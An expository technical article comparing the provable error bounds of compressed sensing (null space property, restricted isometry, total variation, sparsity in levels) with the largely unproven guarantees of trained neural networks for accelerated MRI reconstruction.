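# Error guarantees for learned signal reconstruction compared with compressed sensing

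## The recovery problem and the error bound in question

Compressed sensing is a body of theory and methods for recovering a signal, such as an image, from fewer measurements than the signal has unknown values. Emmanuel Candes, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho laid its foundations around 2004. They proved that if most entries of a signal are zero and the measurements meet a certain condition, solving a convex optimization problem recovers the signal exactly. If the measurements are noisy, the error of the reconstruction is at most a constant times the size of the noise.

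Over the past decade, neural networks trained on example images have replaced the classical methods in many applications. The networks are usually faster and more accurate, but they seldom have an error bound of this kind.

### Measurements in accelerated MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the standard example. An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image, and software computes the image from them. The space of these coefficients is called k-space, and filling it takes time. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced a large public collection of raw scans, reports that an examination often takes more than 30 minutes. Skipping part of k-space shortens the scan. The fastMRI benchmark keeps about a quarter or an eighth of the k-space lines (four-fold or eight-fold acceleration), always including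 a block of the lowest frequencies.

The usual model of the measurements is

y = Ax + e.

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of N numbers, and y is the list of m measurements. The forward operator A is a known m × N matrix. The vector e is unknown noise, and the theory assumes only that its Euclidean length is at most η, the noise level. For a scanner with several receiver coils, *One Block Is Enough* (2026) writes A as the product MFS, where S weights the image by the sensitivity of each coil, F takes the Fourier transform, and M is the mask that discards the skipped part of k-space.

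One experiment in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) used knee images of 320 by 320 pixels, with N = 102,400 unknowns and m = 17,178 measurements, about 17% of N. With a single coil, so few measurements cannot determine the image. The unmeasured positions in k-space can be filled with zeros or any other numbers, and each choice, transformed back, gives a different image that fits the data equally well.

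Using several coils helps because each records its own weighted version of the same coefficients. The total number of measurements can then exceed the number of pixels, so least squares has, in principle, a unique solution. But the coils' views overlap, so inverting the system amplifies the noise. Zbontar and colleagues report that clinics typically accelerate scans by a factor of two to three this way. Beyond that, reconstruction depends on prior knowledge of what images look like.

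Learned reconstruction is already in clinical use. Siemens, General Electric and Philips ship it on their scanners, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology*. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) give typical clinical acceleration factors of two for classical methods and four for learned ones. They attribute this caution to the lack of any way to check a network's output, or to detect a hallucination (a realistic detail that is absent from the true signal), without a full scan for comparison.

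### Null space, norms and sparsity

The null space of A is the set of all vectors z with Az = 0. Adding any such z to a signal x leaves its measurements unchanged, so x and x + z fit the data equally well. When m is smaller than N, the null space has dimension at least N − m, so it contains nonzero vectors.

For example, let A be the 2 × 3 matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The measurements of a signal (x₁, x₂, x₃) are y = (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃), and the null space of A consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). The signals (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) differ by a vector in this null space, so both give y = (1, 1), as does every other vector of the form (t, t, 1 − t).

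To choose among these candidates one needs a measure of size, and three are in common use. The Euclidean norm ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ1 norm ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The count ‖x‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries, which people call the ℓ0 "norm" although it is not strictly a norm. Each leads to its own choice of candidate, or nearly so:

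| Candidate for y = (1, 1) | ‖x‖₂ | ‖x‖₁ | ‖x‖₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 0.82 | 1.33 | 3 |

The third row has the smallest Euclidean length of all candidates, but it has no zeros. The vector (0, 0, 1) has both the smallest ℓ1 norm and the fewest nonzero entries. Compressed sensing exploits this agreement, because minimizing the ℓ1 norm is computationally easy and minimizing the number of nonzero entries in general is not.

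A vector is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero. In the small example, the measurements determine the signal if it is known to be 1-sparse. Two different 1-sparse signals differ in at most two entries, but every nonzero vector in the null space has three nonzero entries, so no two 1-sparse signals can share their measurements. Knowing that the signal is 2-sparse is not enough, since (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are both 2-sparse and have the same measurements.

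Few medical images have mostly zero pixels, though images of blood vessels come closest. Sparsity usually appears only after the image is transformed. The wavelet transform of a natural image, which sorts its content by position and scale, has many negligible coefficients. Many of the differences between adjacent pixels are also negligible. Total-variation minimization relies on this by choosing, among the images consistent with the data, the one with the smallest summed differences.

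Even then the small coefficients are rarely exactly zero, and *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) treats exact sparsity as unrealistic for applications, so the working notion is approximate sparsity. The quantity σₛ(x) is the ℓ1 distance from x to the nearest s-sparse vector, which equals the sum of the absolute values of all but the s largest entries in magnitude. For x = (0.1, 0, 1) and s = 1, it equals 0.1. A signal is compressible if σₛ(x) shrinks quickly as s grows.

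### The robust-recovery bound

A reconstruction map, Rec, is any rule that takes measurements y and returns an estimate of the signal. Genzel and colleagues write the guarantee that compressed sensing provides as

‖x₀ − Rec(y)‖₂ ≤ C · η,

where x₀ is the true signal, y = Ax₀ + e, the noise has length at most η, and C is a small positive constant. As it stands the inequality is incomplete, because everything depends on what it ranges over. The theorem of Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, is explicit on each point.

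The bound holds for every s-sparse signal, without exception and without assuming a probability distribution over signals. It therefore covers even an image unlike any a radiologist has seen, as long as that image is s-sparse. For signals outside this class, a companion theorem gives a longer bound, C₁ · η + C₂ · σₛ(x₀)/√s, which is valid for every vector. The second term accounts for how far the signal is from being s-sparse. When an image is far from sparse, this term makes the bound too large to be useful, although it still holds.

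The error bound holds for every noise vector of length at most η. The noise may be random, come from a systematic scanner fault, or be the worst case, meaning the vector within this limit that makes the error largest. Measurement noise in a hospital is not adversarial, but a bound over all noise vectors is still useful because the user does not have to model the noise.

The same constant C applies to all these signals and all this noise. If C could vary with x₀ and e, any map would satisfy the inequality for nonzero noise, with C equal to the error divided by η. Here C depends only on how nearly A preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Candes and colleagues computed C ≈ 8.82 for one value of the relevant parameter and 10.47 for a slightly worse one. With these constants, even noise one hundredth as long as the signal permits an error of about a tenth of the signal's length. But no method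 can improve on the proportionality to η. Even if an oracle revealed which entries of x₀ are nonzero and ordinary least squares estimated their values, the error would still be about as large as the noise when the noise matches the measurements of some signal supported on those entries.

Finally, the theorem applies only to the map that returns the exact solution of "minimize ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η", with η given as an input, and only when the matrix A meets a stated condition. Any other map needs a new proof, even if it produces better images.

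The error bound for the three-column example can be checked by hand. Suppose the signals are 1-sparse and Rec returns any 1-sparse vector whose measurements lie within η of y. Such a vector always exists, because the true signal is one. The measurements of the estimate and the true signal are then at most 2η apart, and the two vectors differ in at most two entries. For this A, the measurements of a vector with at most two nonzero entries have length at least 0.618 times that of the vector, so the error is at most 2η/0.618, or about 3.24η. If the class grows to include 2-sparse signals, no map satisfies the bound with any constant. When η = 0 the bound requires exact recovery, but (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) produce the same y, and a map can return only one of them.

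The order of the quantifiers matters too. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022) separates guarantees that hold for all signals with one fixed A from "for-each" guarantees, where the signal is fixed first and A is then drawn at random. In the for-each case, recovery succeeds with high probability, but a given draw of A may still fail for some other signal. To guarantee a Euclidean error within a constant factor of the best s-sparse approximation for every signal with one fixed A, m must grow in proportion to N. The for-each version needs only on the order of s·log(N/s) measurements. For exactly sparse signals, that many measurements are also enough to guarantee the bound C · η for every signal with one fixed A.

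### Reconstruction maps that come from training

A trained network is also a reconstruction map, and the inequality makes sense for it. What differs is where the map comes from. In supervised training one collects pairs (yⁱ, xⁱ) of measurements and true signals, and adjusts the network's weights θ to make the sum

ℓ(Net_θ(y¹), x¹) + … + ℓ(Net_θ(yᴹ), xᴹ)

as small as possible. The loss ℓ is often the squared Euclidean distance, and a small penalty on large weights discourages overfitting. The minimization proceeds by gradient descent on small batches of pairs. For MRI the pairs come from full scans: the complete data give xⁱ, and masking part of them gives yⁱ. The fastMRI knee training set has 973 scanned volumes, which make 34,742 image slices. Genzel and colleagues also added fresh random noise to the measurements on each pass through the data. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed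 and the network runs on new patients.

The simplest design is the post-processing network. A fixed formula first produces a crude image, for instance by filling the gaps in k-space with zeros, and the network then removes the artifacts. The method does not use y again after the first step.

A fully learned map also learns the step from measurements to image instead of using the formula. AUTOMAP, an early system for MRI, works this way and does not use A directly. A general linear layer from measurements to pixels has m × N weights, so the knee images above would need about 1.8 billion.

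An unrolled network copies the steps of an iterative algorithm, one step per layer or block. In the version that Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, present as typical, each block computes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − τₜ Aᵀ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ).

The middle term moves the current image towards the measured data, with a learned step size τₜ, and the last term is a learned correction from a convolutional network. The number of blocks is fixed in advance, often at around ten. Most of the best current MRI methods are of this kind, as *UEPS* (2026) notes.

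A generative model G is a network trained on images alone to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. To reconstruct an image, one searches for the z whose image G(z) best fits the measurements. The range of G plays the role that the set of sparse vectors plays in compressed sensing. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, are a newer and more complex variant.

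Reconstruction with a learned regularizer still minimizes the misfit ‖Ax − y‖₂² plus a penalty on unnatural images, but the penalty is learned in training instead of being the ℓ1 norm or total variation. The closely related plug-and-play methods run a classical algorithm but replace the step that handles the penalty with a trained denoiser. Neither approach ties the training to a particular A, so the same learned part can be used with several sampling patterns.

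### Average error, Lipschitz constants and convergence

Papers on these methods do report reassuring properties, and three of them are easy to confuse with the robust-recovery bound.

Training aims at a small average error, and benchmarks measure this average on images that the training did not use. On fastMRI the main score is the squared error divided by the squared norm of the true image. Total-variation minimization reaches about 0.02 on some four-fold accelerated multi-coil knee scans. A small average can hide a severe failure on a single scan. If a network averages about 0.02 over a thousand scans, and on one further scan the error has the same norm as the image itself, the average rises by only about 0.001. Tests with random noise also don't probe the worst direction, because in a space of many thousands of dimensions a random vector almost never points near any particular direction.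 Genzel and colleagues point out that even the winning networks of the fastMRI challenge missed certain tiny pathological features that are rare in the data. The classical bound doesn't rule out such misses either, because it limits only the total Euclidean error, and a reconstruction can lose a lesion of a few dozen pixels while its error stays within C · η.

Another is a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor L by which a map can magnify a difference between two inputs. A map that ignores its input and always returns the same knee has L = 0. It is perfectly stable and nearly always wrong. What L controls is the distance between the outputs with and without noise, and for the error itself the triangle inequality gives

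‖Rec(Ax₀ + e) − x₀‖₂ ≤ ‖Rec(Ax₀) − x₀‖₂ + L · η.

The first term on the right is the error from noise-free data. Proving that it is zero for every signal in the class would give a robust-recovery bound with C = L, but that proof is missing for trained networks. Every network built from the usual components with finite weights has a finite L, though it may be enormous. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the average error under the least favourable distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. This result is of intermediate strength because it protects against a wrong noise model but still bounds only an average.

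The remaining one is convergence. Plug-and-play methods, and some networks that repeat a single block, run until the image stops changing, and several of them have been proved to converge. The proofs show that the iterations approach some vector, which need not be near x₀. This can happen even without learning. In the small example, if the true signal is (0, 0, 1) and there is no noise, gradient descent on the misfit ‖Ax − y‖₂², started from zero with a small enough step, converges to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). That vector fits the data perfectly but is 0.58 away from the true signal.

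### What a missing bound leaves open

None of this shows that trained networks are unstable. The robust-recovery bound must hold for all signals in a class and all noise vectors up to a given size, so establishing it requires a proof, although one signal and noise vector that violate it are enough to refute it for a given C. For most trained networks no such proof is known, and failing to find a counterexample does not prove the bound.

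Experiments have given mixed results. Antun and colleagues found networks for which nearly invisible perturbations caused severe artifacts. Genzel and colleagues later searched for worst-case noise against both their own networks and total-variation minimization, which has a proved bound under suitable assumptions on A. In every scenario they considered, they found networks at least as robust as total-variation minimization, though they explicitly do not claim this for every learned method.

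## How compressed sensing proves its error bound

The classical proof fits on a page. It uses two facts about the minimizer, which hold for every matrix, and one property of A, which only some matrices have. Let x̂ be a solution of

minimize ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η,

with y = Ax₀ + e as before, and let h = x̂ − x₀ be the error vector. The goal is an upper limit on the length of h.

### Two constraints on the error vector

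The true signal x₀ satisfies the program's constraint, because Ax₀ − y = −e and e has length at most η. The minimizer x̂ therefore cannot have a larger ℓ1 norm than x₀.

Feasibility also limits the measurements of the error. Both Ax̂ and Ax₀ lie within η of y, so they are at most 2η apart:

‖Ah‖₂ ≤ 2η.

Candes and colleagues call this the tube constraint. The signals that satisfy it fill a tube around x₀ that is narrow in some directions but infinitely long in the directions of the null space, so the constraint alone does not limit the size of h.

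The comparison of ℓ1 norms supplies the other constraint. Suppose that x₀ is s-sparse. Let S be a set of s positions that contains all its nonzero entries, and let R be the set of remaining positions. Write h_S for the vector that agrees with h on S and is zero elsewhere, and h_R for the same thing on R. On R the signal is zero, so x̂ equals h there. On S, adding h to x₀ can lower the ℓ1 norm by at most ‖h_S‖₁. Hence

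‖x₀‖₁ ≥ ‖x̂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₀‖₁ − ‖h_S‖₁ + ‖h_R‖₁,

and therefore ‖h_R‖₁ ≤ ‖h_S‖₁. This is the cone constraint. At least half of the error, measured in the ℓ1 norm, sits on s positions, even if the signal has a hundred thousand. If x₀ is only approximately sparse, let S hold the positions of its s largest entries. The same calculation then gives

‖h_R‖₁ ≤ ‖h_S‖₁ + 2σₛ(x₀).

### The robust null space property

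An error vector with a large norm could still satisfy both constraints. If the null space of A contained a vector with half its ℓ1 norm on s positions, A would map every multiple of that vector to zero, and the tube constraint would allow all of them. The proof needs a property of A that rules this out.

The robust null space property does so. As *The Sparsity of LASSO-type Minimizers* (2022) defines it, A has the property of order s if there are constants ρ < 1 and τ > 0 such that

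‖v_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖v_R‖₁ + τ‖Av‖₂

for every vector v and every set S of s positions, with R again the remaining positions. For v in the null space the last term vanishes, and any s positions then hold less than half of ‖v‖₁. For other vectors, the last term allows more concentration only if the measurements are large enough to reveal it.

Now put v = h. For an s-sparse signal, the cone constraint lets us replace ‖h_R‖₁ by ‖h_S‖₁, and the tube constraint replaces ‖Ah‖₂ by 2η. The result is ‖h_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖h_S‖₁ + 2τη, or ‖h_S‖₁ ≤ 2τη/(1 − ρ). Since h_S carries at least half of the error, the whole error satisfies ‖h‖₁ ≤ 4τη/(1 − ρ). With the weaker cone constraint for approximately sparse signals, the same algebra gives

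‖h‖₁ ≤ 4τ/(1 − ρ) · η + 2(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · σₛ(x₀).

The Euclidean length of a vector never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, so this already limits ‖h‖₂. But for typical matrices τ grows like √s in this version of the property, which makes the constant poor. A stronger version, one of the family that *Improved bounds for sparse recovery from subsampled random convolutions* (2016) uses, repairs this. It requires

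‖v_S‖₂ ≤ ρ‖v_R‖₁/√s + τ‖Av‖₂,

where τ no longer has to grow with s. To use it, let S hold the s largest entries of h itself. Every entry outside S is then at most ‖h‖₁/s, so the part of h outside S has Euclidean length at most ‖h‖₁/√s, and the new inequality limits the part inside. Adding the two parts and inserting the ℓ1 bound gives

‖h‖₂ ≤ 2(3 + ρ)τ/(1 − ρ) · η + 2(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ) · σₛ(x₀)/√s.

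This is the full form of the robust-recovery bound. For s-sparse signals, the second term is zero and the bound is C · η. The proof assumes nothing about how e arose or which s-sparse signal was measured, so the bound holds for all s-sparse signals at once.

Without noise, the ℓ1 version bounds the error by a constant times σₛ(x₀), the error of the best s-sparse approximation. Albert Cohen, Wolfgang Dahmen and Ronald DeVore named this kind of guarantee instance optimality because the bound adapts to each signal and is smaller for signals that are closer to sparse. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (2011) states that for ℓ1-minimization this guarantee is equivalent to a null space property of A. The Euclidean bound has a less natural second term, an ℓ1 distance divided by √s, because a purely Euclidean version would need m proportional to N.

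### The null space constant of the three-column matrix

In the three-column example, every null space vector is a multiple of (1, 1, −1). For 1-sparse signals, S is a single position. In (1, 1, −1), the entry at any position has size 1 and the other two entries have ℓ1 norm 2, so the ratio is always 1/2. The null space constant is therefore 1/2, which is below 1, so ℓ1-minimization recovers every 1-sparse signal exactly from noise-free measurements. For 2-sparse signals, the worst ratio is 2/1 = 2, so the null space property fails.

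Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, divide by the norm of the whole vector, so in their convention the same constant is 1/3 and the threshold is 1/2 instead of 1. They note that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for recovering all s-sparse signals. It is necessary because the argument fails if some null space vector v has ‖v_S‖₁ ≥ ‖v_R‖₁. In that case, the s-sparse vector v_S and the vector −v_R have the same measurements, and −v_R has an ℓ1 norm at least as small, so v_S is not the unique minimizer. With v = (1, 1, −1) and S the first two positions, these vectors are the signals (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) from the earlier example.

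For this matrix the noise constant is also within reach of a hand calculation. With ρ = 1/2, the smallest τ that works for 1-sparse signals is √5/2, about 1.12. The bound is therefore

‖h‖₁ ≤ 8.94 · η + 6 · σ₁(x₀).

The method that returned any 1-sparse vector consistent with the data had a constant of 3.24. Some of the difference may come from slack in the proof. We can check the second term with the signal (1, 0.1, 0), for which σ₁ = 0.1, measured without noise. Its measurements are (1, 0.1), and ℓ1-minimization returns (0.9, 0, 0.1), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.0, compared with 1.1 for the true signal. The ℓ1 error is 0.3, and the bound permits 0.6.

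### Restricted isometry and its constants

Nobody can do this by hand for a matrix with 102,400 columns, so the classical papers work with a condition that probability theory can handle. The restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Av‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖v‖₂²

holds for every s-sparse v. If δₛ is small, A nearly preserves the length of every s-sparse vector. A has the restricted isometry property of order s if δₛ is below some stated threshold, and the threshold differs from theorem to theorem.

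The condition of Candes and colleagues is δ₃ₛ + 3δ₄ₛ < 2. Restricted isometry applies only to sparse vectors, but the error h has small entries everywhere, even though it is concentrated on s positions. Candes and colleagues therefore cut h into pieces and apply restricted isometry to each one. One piece holds the s positions of the signal, and the remaining entries go into blocks of 3s, in decreasing order of size. Every entry in a block is at most the average of the block before it, so the blocks shrink quickly, and the cone constraint limits their total. Let h₀₁ be the part of h on the s signal positions and the first block together, which is 4s positions. Its measurements have length at least √(1 − δ₄ₛ) · ‖h₀₁‖₂, and the measurements of all the later blocks can cancel at most √((1 + δ₃ₛ)/3) · ‖h₀₁‖₂ of this.

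For δ₄ₛ = 0.2 the two factors are 0.894 and 0.632, so ‖Ah‖₂ ≥ 0.262 · ‖h₀₁‖₂. The whole error is at most 1.155 times as long as h₀₁, and the tube constraint supplies ‖Ah‖₂ ≤ 2η. Together,

‖h‖₂ ≤ 1.155 · 2η/0.262 ≈ 8.82 · η,

which is the constant quoted earlier. For approximately sparse signals the same value of δ₄ₛ gives 12.04 for the noise term and 8.77 for the term in σₛ(x₀)/√s.

Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, improved these estimates. Davenport, Duarte and colleagues, in *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, state the theorem with explicit constants. It requires only δ₂ₛ < √2 − 1, about 0.414, and concludes that

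‖h‖₂ ≤ C₀ · σₛ(x₀)/√s + C₂ · η,

with, writing δ for δ₂ₛ,

C₀ = 2(1 − (1 − √2)δ)/(1 − (1 + √2)δ) and C₂ = 4√(1 + δ)/(1 − (1 + √2)δ).

At δ = 0.2, the common denominator is 0.517, so C₀ = 2.166/0.517 = 4.19 and C₂ = 4.382/0.517 = 8.47. The noise constant C₂ is barely smaller than the 2005 value of 8.82, but the hypothesis is weaker because it concerns 2s-sparse rather than 4s-sparse vectors.

| δ₂ₛ | C₀ (approximate sparsity) | C₂ (noise) |
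|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4.19 | 8.47 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 138 |

The constants grow very large near the threshold, so satisfying the condition narrowly gives only a weak error bound. At δ = 0.2, an oracle given the positions of the nonzero entries has a worst-case error of at most 1.12η. The proved bound without those positions is seven or eight times larger.

Later papers raised the threshold, and Li and Adcock (2016), in *Compressed sensing with local structure*, give 1/√2, about 0.707, as the sharp value for δ₂ₛ. Restricted isometry is still sufficient for recovery but not necessary, as the three-column matrix shows. Even after the most favourable rescaling, its δ₂ is √5/3, about 0.745, which is above all of these thresholds. But because its null space constant is 1/2, ℓ1-minimization still recovers every 1-sparse signal.

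### How many measurements are enough

Random matrices satisfy the restricted isometry property with few rows. If the entries of A are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/m, then for any fixed unit vector v, ‖Av‖₂² is an average of m independent random numbers, each with mean 1. The probability that this average differs from 1 by more than δ falls exponentially with δ²m.

The property requires this for all s-sparse vectors at once. There are at most (eN/s)ˢ ways to choose the s nonzero positions. For each choice, a grid of Cˢ test vectors, for some constant C, is fine enough that bounds on the test vectors extend to all the vectors between them. The probability that any test vector fails is at most the total number of test vectors times the probability that a single one fails. The logarithm of the total number is of order s·log(N/s), so once m exceeds a constant times s·log(N/s)/δ²,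 the single-vector probability is small enough to make the product exponentially small. Davenport and colleagues state the theorem for a wide family of random matrices, with a failure probability of at most 2·exp(−c·δ²m) for some constant c, and note that this number of measurements is optimal up to a constant.

For the knee images and s = 1,000, s·log(N/s) is about 4,600. The experiment had 17,178 measurements, so the order of magnitude is reasonable, although s·log(N/s) must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

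Another advantage of Gaussian matrices is that the same theorem applies when the signal is sparse in any orthonormal basis. For a wavelet basis, the relevant matrix is the product of A and the inverse wavelet transform. This product is Gaussian because A is Gaussian and the transform is orthonormal.

For the Fourier measurements of MRI, the proven guarantees that one fixed A works for all signals are much weaker. Candes and colleagues cover signals with up to C·m/(log N)⁶ nonzero entries if the measured frequencies are chosen at random. For the knee images, (log N)⁶ is about 2.4 million, so C would have to exceed 137 for the theorem to cover even one nonzero entry. A later theorem that Li and Adcock quote replaces the sixth power with log(2m)·log(2N)·log²(2s). With all constants set to 1, it would allow about a dozen nonzero entries. A for-each guarantee, which covers a signal fixed in advance,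 needs only on the order of s·log N measurements. These theorems show how the number of measurements must grow with s and N, but they guarantee almost nothing numerically for an image of this size, even if most of its pixels are zero.

### Total-variation minimization

Later experiments compare networks with total-variation minimization under worst-case noise, so its theoretical guarantees matter here. The total variation of a signal x is ‖Dx‖₁, where D maps x to the differences between neighbouring entries. The first steps of the proof still work with the error differences Dh in place of the error h. Because the true signal is feasible, the minimizer's total variation is no larger than the true signal's, so Dh is concentrated on a few positions, the edges in the image.

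The final step is less straightforward because the constraint applies to the measurements of h, while the concentration property applies to Dh. For one-dimensional Fourier measurements, if the last entry counts as a neighbour of the first, taking differences multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a known number of absolute value at most 2. So ‖Ah‖₂ ≤ 2η implies ‖A(Dh)‖₂ ≤ 4η, and a matrix with δ₄ₛ = 0.2 gives ‖Dh‖₂ ≤ 17.6η for a signal with at most s jumps. With no noise, Dh is zero, so h is constant. If the scan also includes the zero frequency, which fixes the average brightness, then h is zero and recovery is exact.

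When measurements are noisy, a reconstruction can have accurate edges but inaccurate pixel values. For example, an error might rise by 0.001 per pixel over 500 pixels and fall back over the next 500. After subtracting its mean, this error has a Euclidean norm over 140 times that of the differences between its neighboring pixels. A useful proof needs another way to rule out such slow drifts.

Deanna Needell and Rachel Ward proved an error bound for two-dimensional images in *Stable Image Reconstruction Using Total Variation Minimization* (2013). With on the order of s·log N suitable measurements, the pixel error is at most a logarithmic factor times the sum of the noise level and a term for how far the differences between neighboring pixels are from s-sparse. Slightly more measurements remove the logarithmic factor. The proof relates total variation to the decay of wavelet coefficients. Felix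 Krahmer and Ward then extended the result to Fourier measurements, provided the scan picks frequencies at random with a density that falls off as the inverse square of the frequency. Total variation therefore has a robust-recovery bound for some sampling patterns, but the bound does not automatically apply to the mask used on a particular scanner.

### Checking the condition for a given matrix

A theorem guarantees an error bound for a particular reconstruction only if its hypotheses hold in that case. The hypothesis on the measurement matrix A is the hardest to verify.

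Restricted isometry of order 2s is a condition on every set of 2s columns. With N = 102,400 and s = 1,000, the number of such sets has more than 4,000 digits. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that testing whether a given matrix has the property is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for all matrices in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some K columns of an integer matrix are linearly dependent, which Tillmann and Pfetsch had shown to be NP-hard. If K columns are dependent, some nonzero K-sparse vector has zero measurements, and restricted isometry fails for every δ < 1. Otherwise, because the entries are integers, the measurements of unit-length K-sparse vectors cannot be arbitrarily short, and the property holds for some δ just below 1. A fast test for restricted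 isometry would therefore also decide whether some K columns are dependent. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the null space constant is NP-hard too.

These are worst-case results, so some matrices may still be easy to check, as Bandeira and colleagues point out. Their proof also uses values of δ extremely close to 1, so it does not by itself show how hard it is to test for δ = 0.2.

A computer can check some conditions quickly. The simplest uses the coherence of A, which is the largest overlap between two of its columns after scaling them to length 1. Davenport and colleagues show that small coherence implies restricted isometry. But no matrix with many more columns than rows can have a coherence much below 1/√m, so this method certifies only sparsity of the order of √m. At the size of the knee images, it could guarantee that sparse signals have distinct measurements only up to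 about 70 nonzero coefficients out of 102,400. Convex relaxations, which replace the hard problem with an easier one that gives a looser answer, can give upper limits on the null space constant. An upper limit below the threshold is a valid certificate.

The lack of a test hardly matters for a truly Gaussian matrix, because the chance of drawing a bad one is negligible. The theorem's guarantee then applies to the procedure that produced the matrix. This reassurance doesn't apply when the physics of a scanner determines A.

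### The noise level and the sparsity of real images

If the norm of the true noise e exceeds the η given to the program, x₀ may violate the constraint, and the proof then no longer justifies the tube or cone constraint. If η is too large, the bound grows in proportion. In practice, e also includes every mismatch between A and the real scanner, including patient movement, which makes it harder to choose a safe η. *Robustness to unknown error in sparse regularization* (2017) proves bounds for unknown noise levels, but they depend on a further property of A.

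When the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each measurement, its length is typically close to √m · σ, or 131σ for the knee images. Davenport and colleagues set η to twice that length, which the noise exceeds with a probability that falls exponentially in m. At δ = 0.2 the proved error is then about 17 times the typical length of the noise. They also analyse a variant, the Dantzig selector, that limits the residual's overlap with each column of A instead of its total length. The error then grows like √(s·log N) · σ instead of √m · σ. This is much better for very sparse signals, but the improvement depends on the noise being random.

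Approximate sparsity can weaken the bound more than the noise does. Davenport and colleagues show a photograph that looks good after all but the largest 10% of its wavelet coefficients are set to zero. For the knee images, keeping 10% would mean s = 10,240, which makes s·log(N/s) about 23,600, more than the number of measurements. A smaller s makes the condition on A easier to meet but increases σₛ(x₀).

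The size of the second term depends on how quickly the coefficients decay. Candes and colleagues consider signals whose k-th largest coefficient is at most a constant times k⁻ʳ, with r > 1. For these signals, the second term shrinks at the same rate as the error of the best s-sparse approximation as s grows. If N = 102,400, s = 1,000, C₀ = 4.19 and the k-th coefficient equals k⁻ʳ, the second term is 0.7% of the signal's ℓ₂ norm for r = 1.5. For r = 1, which is roughly the decay rate for wavelet coefficients of an image with sharp edges, it is 48%, although keeping the 1,000 largest coefficients would leave an error of only 2.5%.

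### The flip test

A more basic problem for MRI is that the sampling patterns that work well violate the uniform condition. Ben Adcock, Anders Hansen and coworkers demonstrated this with a numerical experiment called the flip test. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (Bastounis and Hansen, 2014) describes the test as follows.

1. Take the wavelet coefficients of an image, compute the undersampled measurements, and reconstruct by ℓ1-minimization.
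2. Reverse the order of the coefficients, so that the large ones move from the coarse scales to the fine ones. Measure this new signal with the same sampling pattern and reconstruct it.
3. Undo the reversal and compare the two results.

Reordering the coefficients leaves σₛ unchanged because σₛ depends only on their sizes. If the uniform bound explained the good result in step 1, the reversed signal, which has the same bound, should be reconstructed about equally well. In Bastounis and Hansen's experiments, it is reconstructed far worse. They list nine applications in which this happens, including MRI, tomography, electron microscopy and radio interferometry. The test fails even with 97% of the possible measurements. In each case, either the uniform bound is false or its constants are too large to explain the quality of the reconstruction.

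Coarse wavelets have most of their content at low frequencies and fine wavelets at high frequencies, so the matrix that turns wavelet coefficients into Fourier coefficients consists roughly of separate blocks, one per scale. If an image has 500 large coefficients at each of eight scales, a good sampling pattern takes enough measurements in each frequency band to recover the 500 coefficients at the corresponding scale. Uniform recovery of all 4,000-sparse signals would require many more measurements, because some of those signals have all 4,000 nonzero coefficients at the finest scale.

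Choosing frequencies uniformly at random does not help. The theorems for that scheme require a number of samples proportional to N times the largest squared entry of the Fourier-to-wavelet matrix. Li and Adcock note that for Fourier measurements and Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, this entry equals 1, the largest possible value, so the required number exceeds N. In practice, uniformly random patterns miss the few low frequencies that carry most of the image.

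### Sparsity in levels

In *Breaking the Coherence Barrier*, Adcock, Hansen and colleagues (2017) developed a theory closer to what scanners do. It replaces the single number s with a list (s₁, …, sᵣ), one for each wavelet scale, and a signal belongs to the class if it has at most sₖ nonzero coefficients at each scale k. A matching list for the sampling pattern gives the number of measurements in each frequency band.

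Bastounis and Hansen repeated the flip test for this class, shuffling coefficients only within each scale. They tried 1,000 random shuffles on each of four images, using between 12% and 97% of the measurements. The relative error barely changed, and at 12% sampling it stayed between 3.90% and 4.06%. This is evidence for uniform recovery within the class, although 1,000 shuffles of one image are a tiny sample of the signals in it.

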